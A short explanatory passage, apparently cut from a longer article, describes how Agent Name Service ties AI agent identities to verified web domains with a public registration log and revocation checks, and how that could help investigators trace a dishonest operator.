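Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, ties agents' identities to web domains, which exist outside the ledger. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, an operator has to prove that it controls a domain before it can register an agent under it. Each version of the agent gets its own name, and anyone can read the log of registrations. Other systems can check whether a registration has been revoked, which ERC-8004 does not offer. For the lithium seller, the domain could lead an investigator to the registrar that sold it, which may have the buyer's payment details. A dishonest operator could still buy new domains for a few dollars each, but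 every purchase would give investigators another transaction to trace.
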